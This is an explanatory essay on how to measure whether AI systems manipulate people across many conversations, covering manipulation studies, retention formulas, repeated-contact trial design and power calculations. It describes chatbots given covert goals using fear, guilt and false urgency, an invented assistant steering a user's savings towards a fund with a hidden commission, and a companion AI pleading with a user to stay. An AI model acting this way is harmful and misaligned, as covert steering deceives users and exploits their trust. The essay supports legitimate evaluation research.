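# Measuring whether an AI can manipulate people over many sessions: repeated-contact trials, user panels and simulated users

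## What multi-session manipulation is and what a study of it must measure

In multi-session manipulation, an AI system manipulates the same person towards one goal over several separate conversations. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot, so someone who leaves and comes back the next evening starts a second one. They observe that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on behaviour within a single session.

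Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city starts talking to an AI assistant in the evenings. For three weeks it asks about her job interviews, remembers her sister's name and takes her side in a quarrel with a neighbour. Then it suggests that she move her savings into a particular fund, and she does. Nobody has told her that the company running the assistant earns a commission on the fund. A reviewer who read only the first or last conversation would find just small talk or a short, polite investment tip.

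The case is invented, but its elements are common. More than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40 percent of those under 50, turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study cited in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026). Criminals already befriend people and then make a request of them in the same way, in a fraud known as pig-butchering. Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when researchers simulated this fraud, participants trusted a chatbot more than a human scammer and more often did what it asked.

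### Persuasion, manipulation and what to count

Whether the assistant manipulated the woman depends on how it got her to agree. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* leaves open whether every influence that is neither of those counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how each affects a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around their capacity to reason by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives a medical example: one model supplies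 facts that help someone make a good decision about their health, and another uses fear to push them into a bad one. In the savings case, the hidden commission is enough to raise the charge of manipulation, even if the fund is a decent one. Had the assistant disclosed the commission and set out the fees and risks, the same transfer could have resulted from honest persuasion.

A tester can then measure efficacy, which is how far an AI's influence changes what people believe or do, and propensity, which is how often the AI attempts manipulation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) measured something close to pure propensity by asking models to argue for harmful positions and recording whether they tried. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.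 These rates don't show whether any of the attempts would have changed a real person's mind.

Both numbers also depend on how the tester sets up the model. Elicitation means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows the most it can do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the model's instructions contained a hidden incentive, and at every turn the model was offered three manipulative tactics, drawn at random from three families such as emotional levers and social norms. It could use one or none, and its instructions encouraged it to vary its choice. Ordinary products are not usually set up this way. A test with elicitation shows what the model could do for an operator who wants to manipulate people, while a test without it shows what the model does to customers by default.

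Developers have a practical interest in the first of these. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its risk domains and counts a model below the company's capability thresholds as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. A company may therefore want to claim that its model could not manipulate people on a serious scale, but a test of one conversation gives that claim little support if the dangerous ability takes three weeks to appear.

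### Two effects that need several sessions

Relationship-building is the growth of trust, attachment or reliance over sessions, which can make a later request more likely to succeed. A study can observe its effect by counting how many people comply with a late request, such as moving their savings on day 22. That rate needs a comparison, because some people would have moved the money on the first evening. The comparison group can be similar people who get the same request in their first session, or who get it after three weeks with an assistant that was civil but did not try to build a relationship. The second comparison separates the effect of the relationship from the effect of familiarity with the software.

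The request need not concern money. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man who tried to end things with an AI character and received pleas such as "Keep me anyway". He knew that software had generated the words, but part of him still felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. One man's story can't show how common this is, and psychologists are cautious about what to call such bonds. Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful connections but did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This is a reason to record what people do when the AI asks for something, and to use questionnaire scores for closeness as supporting evidence.

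Gradual steering moves a belief or choice in steps too small to notice or measure individually. To detect it, the researcher asks the same question after every session, say on a scale from 0 to 100, and measures the slope of a line fitted through the answers. If an AI moves someone by two points a session, she goes from 60 to 84 in twelve sessions. Opinions also drift because of the news or a talk with a friend, so the study should measure the difference between her slope and that of comparable people whom no AI is steering. Measuring only at the start and the end would not distinguish gradual steering from a jump of 24 points in one conversation.

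Either effect can occur without the other. A warm assistant may earn trust and never use it, and a dull one may shift an opinion by always choosing which facts to mention. To measure either effect, a researcher must decide three things in advance, which *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) sets out in general form: what alternative history to compare the person's with, what observable probe to use, and how long after the interaction to use it. In the savings case, these might be three weeks with a neutral assistant, the transfer itself, and a check a month later on whether she still thinks it was a good idea.

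### The single-session standard

Akbulut and colleagues show how much a careful test of one conversation can establish. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment and not from, say, trusting people choosing the chatbot.

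Two of the three groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, and in both the model had a covert goal. In the explicit-steering group, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicit group, it was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. The third group, the control, turned over static information cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares persuasive conversation with persuasive text, which is a harder test for the AI than a comparison with no persuasive material.

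Afterwards everyone gave their view again and made two decisions. In the policy tasks they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars. In the finance tasks they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, and could then ask for a financial adviser and stake real bonus money on their strategy. In the health tasks they chose between two food supplements and could give up bonus money for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

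They report results as odds ratios. In the finance tasks, 502 people in the explicit group started out opposed to the model's goal and 327 of them switched sides, so the odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87. In the control group, 153 of 435 switched, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

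| Outcome, compared with the cards (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

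The model changed beliefs more than it changed behaviour, and it did best in finance. In health it did no better than the cards on either behavioural measure, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results differed significantly between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The weak health result needs careful reading, though, because the health control cards were also persuasive. Written as reviews from a focus group, they strengthened beliefs in 58% of the control participants to whom the measure applied, against 17% for the finance cards. Under explicit steering, the model's figures were 59% in health and 49% in finance, so the gap between 1.04 and 4.76 comes mostly from the cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger baselines may explain part of the difference between domains. In any study of manipulation,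 the choice of control group can determine whether the AI looks dangerous.

### Propensity did not predict efficacy

To measure propensity, the team had a second language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups, so the more frequent cues brought no detectable gain in efficacy.

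The correlations within conversations were mixed. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those exposed to attacks on an out-group, or to attempts to sow doubt about their sources of information, were more likely to. This is weak evidence about which tactics work, because nobody randomised which cues participants saw. The model may have produced more appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting. The automated judge was also unreliable on borderline cases, agreeing with human raters only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set.

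A simpler explanation for the similar outcomes may be that ordinary arguments caused most of the changes of mind in both groups. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome persuasive efficacy because it includes any change of mind, even one produced by a sound argument. The data can't settle whether ordinary arguments explain the result, but the possibility shows why a study needs to count manipulative cues and also measure changes in people. Neither measure alone can show whether manipulation changed anyone.

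### What one conversation leaves out

The experiments end within minutes of the conversation, so they can't show whether a new belief lasts until the next day. The model and the participant also start as strangers, with no earlier kindness for the model to draw on, so the experiments don't test relationship-building.

A single-session measure would miss gradual steering for a different reason. Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as strengthened only if it moves at least half of the way to the end of the scale, so a person who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale has to reach 80. If an AI moved her two points per session, she would reach 84 after twelve sessions, but none of those sessions would count as strengthening her belief. The threshold is sensible for finding large effects in one session, but it was not meant to detect small effects that add up.

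Short tests can also overstate an AI's influence. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, warns of the novelty effect, in which people react to a tool partly because it is new to them. Some of the influence a study records in a first conversation might fade as the chatbot becomes familiar. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues more broadly that manipulation and unhealthy relationships arise from patterns of repeated interaction, which conventional evaluations miss.

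Another concern is ecological validity, meaning how closely a study's conditions match ordinary life. The participants were paid crowd-workers discussing a set topic, and in the policy tasks they could not leave the browser window to check whether the charities existed. For ethical reasons, the team could not expose anyone to real harm. They did not test companionship or romance, where long relationships cause the most concern. Even in the non-explicit group, the model had a covert goal, so neither chatbot group shows how the product behaves with ordinary customers. King says that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

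### Three ways to study longer contact

Researchers have three main ways to follow the same person, real or simulated, across sessions. A repeated-contact trial is a randomised controlled trial in which participants return for many conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI, and those with an AI completed 12 sessions in three weeks. A product panel follows real users of a product through surveys, usage logs or both. It captures ordinary use, but without random assignment it is hard to tell whether a chatbot made people lonely or lonely people sought it out. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of the conversation, as in the synthetic dialogues that Akbulut and colleagues ran alongside their experiments. It lets testers run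 long and harmful scenarios without exposing people to them, but the results apply to people only if the model responds as a person would.

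## How influence builds up or fades between sessions

If one conversation with an AI moves people three points on a 100-point opinion scale, twenty conversations would move them 60 points only if people kept all of each change until the next session and the twentieth conversation moved them as far as the first. Neither is a safe assumption. Between sessions, people forget arguments, read the news and talk to friends who disagree. After three weeks, the AI may have earned enough trust to push harder, or it may have run out of new things to say.

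### A formula for accumulation

A simple formula includes the fading:

B(t) = r·B(t−1) + d

B(t) is the total shift in a person's belief, in points, just after session t. The push, d, is the number of points each session adds. Retention, r, is the share of the earlier shift that remains at the next session, from 0 (all of it fades) to 1 (none of it fades). Before the first session, the shift is zero.

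In an invented example, each session pushes a person 3 points, and she keeps 90% of her total shift between sessions (r = 0.9). She ends the first session at 3 points. By the second she has kept 2.7, and the new push takes her to 5.7. By the third she has kept 5.13, and the push takes her to 8.13. The table continues the calculation and compares it with two other values of r.

| Sessions | r = 1 (nothing fades) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
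|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 19.5 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 26.4 | 6.0 |

The total levels off because people lose a share of whatever they have accumulated. At r = 0.9, someone who has moved 30 points loses 3 of them before the next session, which adds 3 back. The total can't pass d/(1−r), which is 30 points when r is 0.9 and 6 points when r is 0.5.

The first row is the same in every column, so a one-session experiment can't show which of these outcomes will follow. The ceiling is also very sensitive to r when r is high. If retention is known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.95, the ceiling could be anywhere from 20 to 60 points.

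### When trust changes the size of the push

The formula uses the same push for every session, but relationship-building, if it works, should make later pushes larger. Suppose (the values are again invented) that the first session moves someone by one point, that growing trust adds 0.2 points to each later push, and that r is 0.9. The twentieth push is then 4.8 points, and the total after twenty sessions is about 31. Multiplying the first session's effect by twenty would predict 20 points, and using the formula with a constant push would predict about 9. Simple multiplication can therefore underestimate the total as well as overestimate it.

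There is a little evidence that people's regard for a chatbot grows with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, participants rated the chatbot as more competent as the sessions went on, whether or not it adapted to them. The rise was small (a standardised effect size of 0.15), and their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Higher competence ratings also do not show that the chatbot became more persuasive. The chatbot's influence could just as well fade over time. The novelty effect would make it strongest in early sessions, and in one trial of relationships with AI the chatbot's appeal declined over four weeks.

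Requests add a complication because a person either complies or doesn't. Suppose the woman in the savings example will move her money only once her trust in the assistant reaches 20 on some scale, and her trust follows the same formula, with a push of 3 and r = 0.9. After ten sessions her trust would be 19.5 and she would refuse. After eleven it would be 20.6 and she would agree. A test would record no effect whether it made the request in the first session or after the tenth. If r were 0.5, her trust would never pass 6, and she would refuse however many sessions she had.

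Real people have different thresholds, so in a large group a few would comply early and the compliance rate would climb gradually. But the early rate would still be a poor predictor of the later one.

### How much of one conversation survives

Several research teams have contacted people again weeks or months after a conversation with an AI. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for policies in text chats with people in the UK. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026 the team invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of 10 months after the conversation.

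Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at the follow-up (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

On these figures the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but the difference is uncertain. Dividing the ends of the AI's interval by 12.9 gives a retained share between 3% and 26%, and the top of the human interval also works out at 26%. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did, which is as much as the data support. They had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not committed to its analysis in advance. But they make the good point that people who had only been polite to the researchers, or had clicked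 carelessly, would be unlikely to show the same lean months later.

Even less of the effect on behaviour remained. In a separate experiment, the same team gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound, asked again, and detected no effect of either conversation. The estimated gap between the AI and the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to a third of the original gap might have remained undetected.

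Retention may not matter much for a one-off act. If the woman in the savings example has already moved her money, losing her enthusiasm for the fund ten months later does her little good.

Studies with shorter follow-ups have found more of the effect remaining. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, re-surveyed people one month after they had talked politics with GPT-4o. The share of the immediate effect that remained was 36% in one set of conversations and 42% in the other. The calculation included only people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded could not be mistaken for a change in belief.

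Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher as ways to persuade people that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. A placebo group watched an unrelated video. Of 5,198 participants, 3,412 came back after five weeks. By then, the chatbot's effect on a five-point scale had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196, so each had kept a little over half. This is some evidence that fading depends more on people and topics than on whether an AI did the persuading.

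People's views of candidates seem harder to change than their views of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chat of about six minutes moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that roughly one third of the shift remained a month later.

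OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an older test in which voice conversations meant to shift people's party preferences had an effect of only 0.8% a week later. It reports the immediate effect as 65% of what human conversations achieved, so the two figures can't be used to calculate how much of the effect lasted. Still, the result suggests that some effects may disappear within days.

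### A case where nothing faded

One small study of moral judgment contrasts with all of these. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below.

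Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days. In the cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 before the discussion to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe this as an effect that grew stronger, but the two later ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings of the neutral cases also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38, and subtracting that drift leaves a shift of 0.47 points on both occasions. On this reading the effect did not grow, but all of it lasted two weeks, compared with the one third to one half that survived a month or so in the political studies.

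I would not put much weight on it yet.

The sample is small. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this drift as the explanation. With only eight cases to rate, some people may also have remembered their previous answers. The influence did not spread far. An early effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared from the overall measure by the second week.

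### From a follow-up to a value of r

Retention depends on the gap between sessions, so a follow-up after a month gives r only for someone who talks to the AI once a month. To get r for daily or weekly sessions, a researcher has to assume how the shift fades, and the simplest assumption is that people lose the same percentage of the remaining shift every day. If 36% of a shift survives 30 days, then about 97% survives each day and 79% each week. The table applies this assumption to the lowest one-month figure for GPT-4o and to the five-week figure from Chen and colleagues, with the same invented push of 3 points and twenty sessions.

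| Gap between sessions | r if 36% survives 30 days | Total shift | r if 57% survives 35 days | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.97 | 44 | 0.98 | 52 |
| One week | 0.79 | 14 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 30 days | 0.36 | 4.7 | 0.62 | 7.8 |

If influence fades this way, twenty conversations held over twenty days would have about nine times the effect of the same twenty spread over twenty months.

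However, the assumption of steady fading is probably wrong. If people lost 64% of a shift every month, only 0.004% would remain after ten months, but about 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up. The two studies used different AI systems and prompts, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, much of the change fades early and a smaller part lasts.

Any part of the effect that lasts adds up across sessions. Suppose that 64% of each push disappears overnight and the remaining 36% never fades. A follow-up at one month would again find 36%, but twenty sessions would produce a total of about 24 points, whether they were daily or monthly. So for monthly sessions, the same follow-up result is consistent with a total of either 4.7 or about 24 points. Even if only the 14% that survived ten months is permanent, twenty pushes of 3 points would leave about 8 points, provided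 each left the same amount.

For political opinions and a gap of about a month, the evidence puts r between one third and 0.6. People often return to assistants and companions after only a day or a week, and these studies barely constrain r for gaps that short. A researcher could narrow the range cheaply by contacting different groups after one day, one week and one month, which would show how the effect fades over time.

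### What a second conversation would add

Following up a single conversation, even if it measured the fading perfectly, would not show how large the push is in later sessions, and the formula requires the push from every session. Suppose two chatbots each move people 3 points in a first conversation, and 1.5 points remain a month later. One has used up its arguments, so a second conversation adds nothing and people stay at 1.5. The other has gained people's trust, so a second conversation adds 4.5 points and brings them to 6. A follow-up of the first conversation alone would give identical results for both.

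The size of the first push varies widely in the studies so far. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share of people who intended to vote for the AI's candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. None of these pushes can stay the same size over many sessions. For example, with the 12.9 points of the 2026 study and a daily r of 0.97, the formula gives a ceiling of more than 380 points on a 100-point scale.

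Large persuasive effects must therefore shrink over repeated sessions, possibly for two reasons. People who already agree have less room to move. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. The AI may also run out of new information. Across that study's conditions, persuasive effect closely tracked the number of factual claims per conversation, and the AI made about 37 on average. If people change their minds because they hear new claims, the AI has fewer left for a second conversation about the same policy.

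The argument that an AI's influence grows over repeated sessions rests on relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, while messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An AI that has been someone's confidant for weeks is no longer a stranger, but their experiments can't show how much that adds to its influence. Many participants took part in several sessions, roughly four conversations each on average, but each conversation within a study was about a different issue, so the repetition did not build towards one goal. The team leaves the effect of repeated conversations to future work. *Talk2AI* (2026) observes that the wider literature on persuasion by AI often treats attitude change as a single end-point, when it is a process that unfolds over time.

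Retention might also change with repetition. Someone who has defended a new opinion to her friends for three weeks may hold it more firmly than someone who adopted it yesterday, so r would rise along with the total. Or she may grow suspicious of an assistant that keeps returning to the same subject, and both r and d would fall. Trust fades at its own rate, which follow-ups on opinions and donations don't measure.

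To separate these possibilities, researchers have to ask the study's question just before and just after each session. The rise during a session then measures how much that session influenced people, and the drop before the next one measures how well that influence lasted, both relative to a comparison group.

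## How a repeated-contact trial is designed, and what it costs

To measure a belief before and after every session, researchers need participants who keep coming back and a second group to compare them with. In *Tailored to you*, for example, a Google DeepMind team had people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Neither trial was mainly about manipulation, but a manipulation trial would need the same parts.

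### Recruitment, baseline and assignment

Both teams recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the UK census on age, gender and race. The DeepMind team needed people who would stay, so it asked everyone to commit to all five days before they took a long survey about their lives, personality and values. Of the 1,381 people who finished the survey, 1,107 completed the first session. The team had excluded 82 for careless or mostly empty answers, and most of the others who missed the session didn't come back after the survey.

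A baseline survey records what people think before they talk to the AI. To measure gradual steering, the survey has to include the opinion the AI will target, preferably among a dozen unrelated ones so that participants can't guess which one is being studied. Asking about that opinion twice, a few days apart, would show how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to change them.

Random assignment should come after screening. Kirk and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks before randomising anyone, so these exclusions could not make the groups different. They then randomised how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship (five levels), whether the conversations were about personal wellbeing or UK politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. This gives 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. The comparison of memory with no memory still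 uses everyone, 999 people against 997. But the design is much weaker for testing whether memory matters only when the AI is also warm, because that test depends on the small groups.

The treatment also has to stay the same for weeks, but a participant can get a chatbot to depart from its instructions. Kirk and colleagues therefore set the level of warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They tested this with simulated users who asked the AI to change its style midway through a conversation. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models that relied on written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. The test used stronger settings than the trial, so the treatment may have been somewhat easier to change in the trial.

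A pilot can catch other problems. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the DeepMind team noticed the chatbot making some conversations increasingly emotional, and rewrote the instructions for every group.

### What each comparison group isolates

| Comparison group | What the difference from the treated group measures |
|---|---|
| No AI | Everything that comes with having the assistant, including the time spent talking and its novelty |
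| Neutral AI on the same schedule | The AI's goal and tactics, with ordinary contact subtracted |
| Same AI without memory | What the AI gains by remembering the person |
| Same AI for one session only | What repetition adds |

People assigned to a group with no AI may still use chatbots at home, and researchers can't stop them. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began. The DeepMind team reran its analyses to account for how often participants used other chatbots, and the main results held, but the team had only participants' own reports of that use.

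If a team can afford only one comparison group, a neutral AI is the most informative. In the savings example, it would be an assistant that chats every evening and remembers the sister's name but has no goal involving the fund. A difference in how many people move their money would then come from what the AI was trying to do. The trial of flattering AI described earlier included both a neutral AI and a group without AI, so researchers could separate the effect of flattery from the effect of having a chatbot.

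A trial comparing an AI with and without memory needs to give the AI the same instructions in both groups. In *Tailored to you*, the memory group's chatbot had extra instructions on how to personalise its replies. After the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, people in that group were less willing to act on its advice than people in the control group. The team suggests that the difference in instructions may be the reason.

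To study the effect of repetition, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. They recruited from the same pool for both trials but did not randomise people between them, so they treat comparisons between one session and a month of sessions as non-causal. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one. A trial can avoid this problem by recruiting everyone for the month and then assigning some of them to a single conversation, although those people may be disappointed and not return for the final survey.

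### Sessions and memory

In *Tailored to you*, each session opened at noon Eastern Time and closed at ten the next morning. People talked for 15 to 20 minutes on a topic the team chose, such as setting boundaries with someone who drains them. The team sent three reminders and removed anyone who missed a day. Kirk and colleagues used conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, let people choose from 25 topics and allowed one missed session a week.

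A strict schedule keeps the gaps between sessions equal, which matters because the length of the gap affects how much participants retain from one session to the next. A lenient schedule keeps more participants in the trial and is closer to how people normally use a product.

Chatbots do not automatically remember earlier conversations, so researchers have to add memory. The DeepMind team had a language model summarise each conversation and merge the summary with the earlier ones overnight, then gave the result to the chatbot before the next session. Another group's chatbot used the intake survey instead and received no new information during the week. Kirk and colleagues used daily summaries and combined them each week. If a summary leaves out a participant's quarrel with a neighbour, for example, the AI can't bring it up in week three, and the trial may underestimate what an assistant with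 a full record could do.

### What to ask, and when

Daily questions have to be short. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. They also asked people how much they supported the policy before and after each political conversation, so that they could separate the change during a conversation from how much of it faded afterwards.

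Researchers can save longer questionnaires for the end of the week. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated seven aspects of attachment on Fridays, such as whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The weekly tasks also included discussing moral dilemmas with the AI and deciding whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have left the results of these influence tasks for a separate paper.

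Exit measures can test what people do as well as what they say. The DeepMind team asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and said it would pay for each valid one. An assistant offered twenty suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The team measured reliance on the AI by counting the impossible uses people copied. Kirk and colleagues told people that the AI's servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to it or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye did so on their own time. In a trial of manipulation, the equivalent would be the late request to move savings, with invented funds and real bonus money.

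The trial ends with a debriefing. The DeepMind team told every participant, including those who had left early, which group they had been in, and offered to delete their data. Kirk and colleagues also debriefed participants weekly with educational material, and gave them a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers.

These protections are harder to fit into a trial of covert influence. A weekly debrief that explained the AI's goal would end the experiment. Delaying the debrief until a follow-up a month after the last session would leave people with a belief the researchers had planted. One compromise is to use topics on which a wrong belief does little harm for a few weeks, but the results are less informative about high-stakes decisions.

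### The growth model

With answers after every session, researchers can fit a growth model, which describes each group's average as a line over time:

y = a + b1·A + b2·t + b3·A·t + u0 + u1·t + e

Here y is a person's answer on the 0 to 100 scale. A is 1 for people who talk to the AI under test and 0 for people with the neutral AI, and t counts sessions, starting from 0 for the first. The other terms are:

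- a, the neutral group's average after the first session;
- b1, the gap between the groups after the first session;
- b2, the number of points the neutral group drifts per session;
- b3, the number of extra points per session in the treated group;
- u0 and u1, how far one person's starting level and slope differ from her group's average;
- e, the leftover variation from day to day.

Suppose a is 50, b1 is 3, b2 is 0.2 and b3 is 0.1. The neutral group goes from 50 after the first session to 53.8 after the twentieth, and the treated group goes from 53 to 58.7. The gap grows from 3 points to 4.9. A single-session study could have detected the initial 3 points but not the 1.9 added over later sessions.

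b3 is the sign of gradual steering because it leaves out both the neutral group's drift and any jump in the first conversation. But an honest tutor who convinces someone a little more each week would also produce a positive b3. To call the result manipulation, researchers have to read the transcripts and find deception or pressure in them.

The person-level terms are needed because twenty answers from one person are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. If she is drifting to the left for her own reasons, all her answers will reflect that. Without u1, the analysis would count her drift as evidence about the AI, and the estimate of the AI's effect would look far more precise than it is.

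Both trials used models of this kind and assumed that change follows a straight line, but influence that fades between sessions builds up quickly at first and then levels off. In the earlier example with a push of 3 points and retention of 0.9, the total rises by 16.5 points between the first session and the tenth, and by 6.8 over the next ten. Morgan, White and Frost (2023), in *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, simulated clinical trials with this kind of mismatch. When the gap between groups did not grow in proportion to time, the straight-line model's chance of detecting the effect could be far from what the researchers had planned for.

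As a remedy, they suggest a model that gives each group a separate average at every time point and compares the groups at the end. This model makes no assumption about the shape of the change, but it is less likely to detect a steady drift. Researchers can use the straight-line model as the main analysis and the freer model as a check, provided they commit to both before they see the data.

### How many people

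Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give a formula for the number of people each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (slope SD² + residual SD² / S) / b3²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. The residual SD is the typical size of e, and the slope SD is how much people's slopes differ. S measures how widely the sessions are spread, and is the sum of their squared distances from the middle of the series.

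This example uses invented values of 15 for the residual SD, 0.5 for the slope SD and 0.1 points per session for b3. With twenty sessions, S is 665.

- Day-to-day variation: 15² / 665 = 0.338
- Add the variation in slopes: 0.338 + 0.5² = 0.588
- Divide by b3²: 0.588 / 0.01 = 58.8
- Multiply by 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7: about 920 people per group

With five sessions, S is only 10, so day-to-day variation contributes 22.5 and the sum is 22.75. The trial then needs about 35,700 people per group, because the steering adds up to only 0.4 points over the five sessions, while answers vary by 15.

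The formula can also give the smallest effect that a trial of a given size is likely to detect. *Tailored to you* planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a moderate standardised difference of 0.30, and ended with about 330. With the invented values, 330 people per group and five sessions would give 80% power only if b3 were about one point a session, ten times the steering in the example.

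The slope SD is the invented value that most needs checking. In the DeepMind trial, people rated after each session whether they would act on the chatbot's advice, on a seven-point scale. Rescaled to 100 points, the published estimates imply a residual SD of about 16, close to the invented 15, but a slope SD of about 1.7, more than three times the invented one. At that value, a trial with twenty sessions would need about 5,000 people per group. This number is probably too high, because people drifting that fast for a month would reach the end of the scale. The slope estimate is also imprecise. Zhao and Edland recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible values, which is wide in this case.

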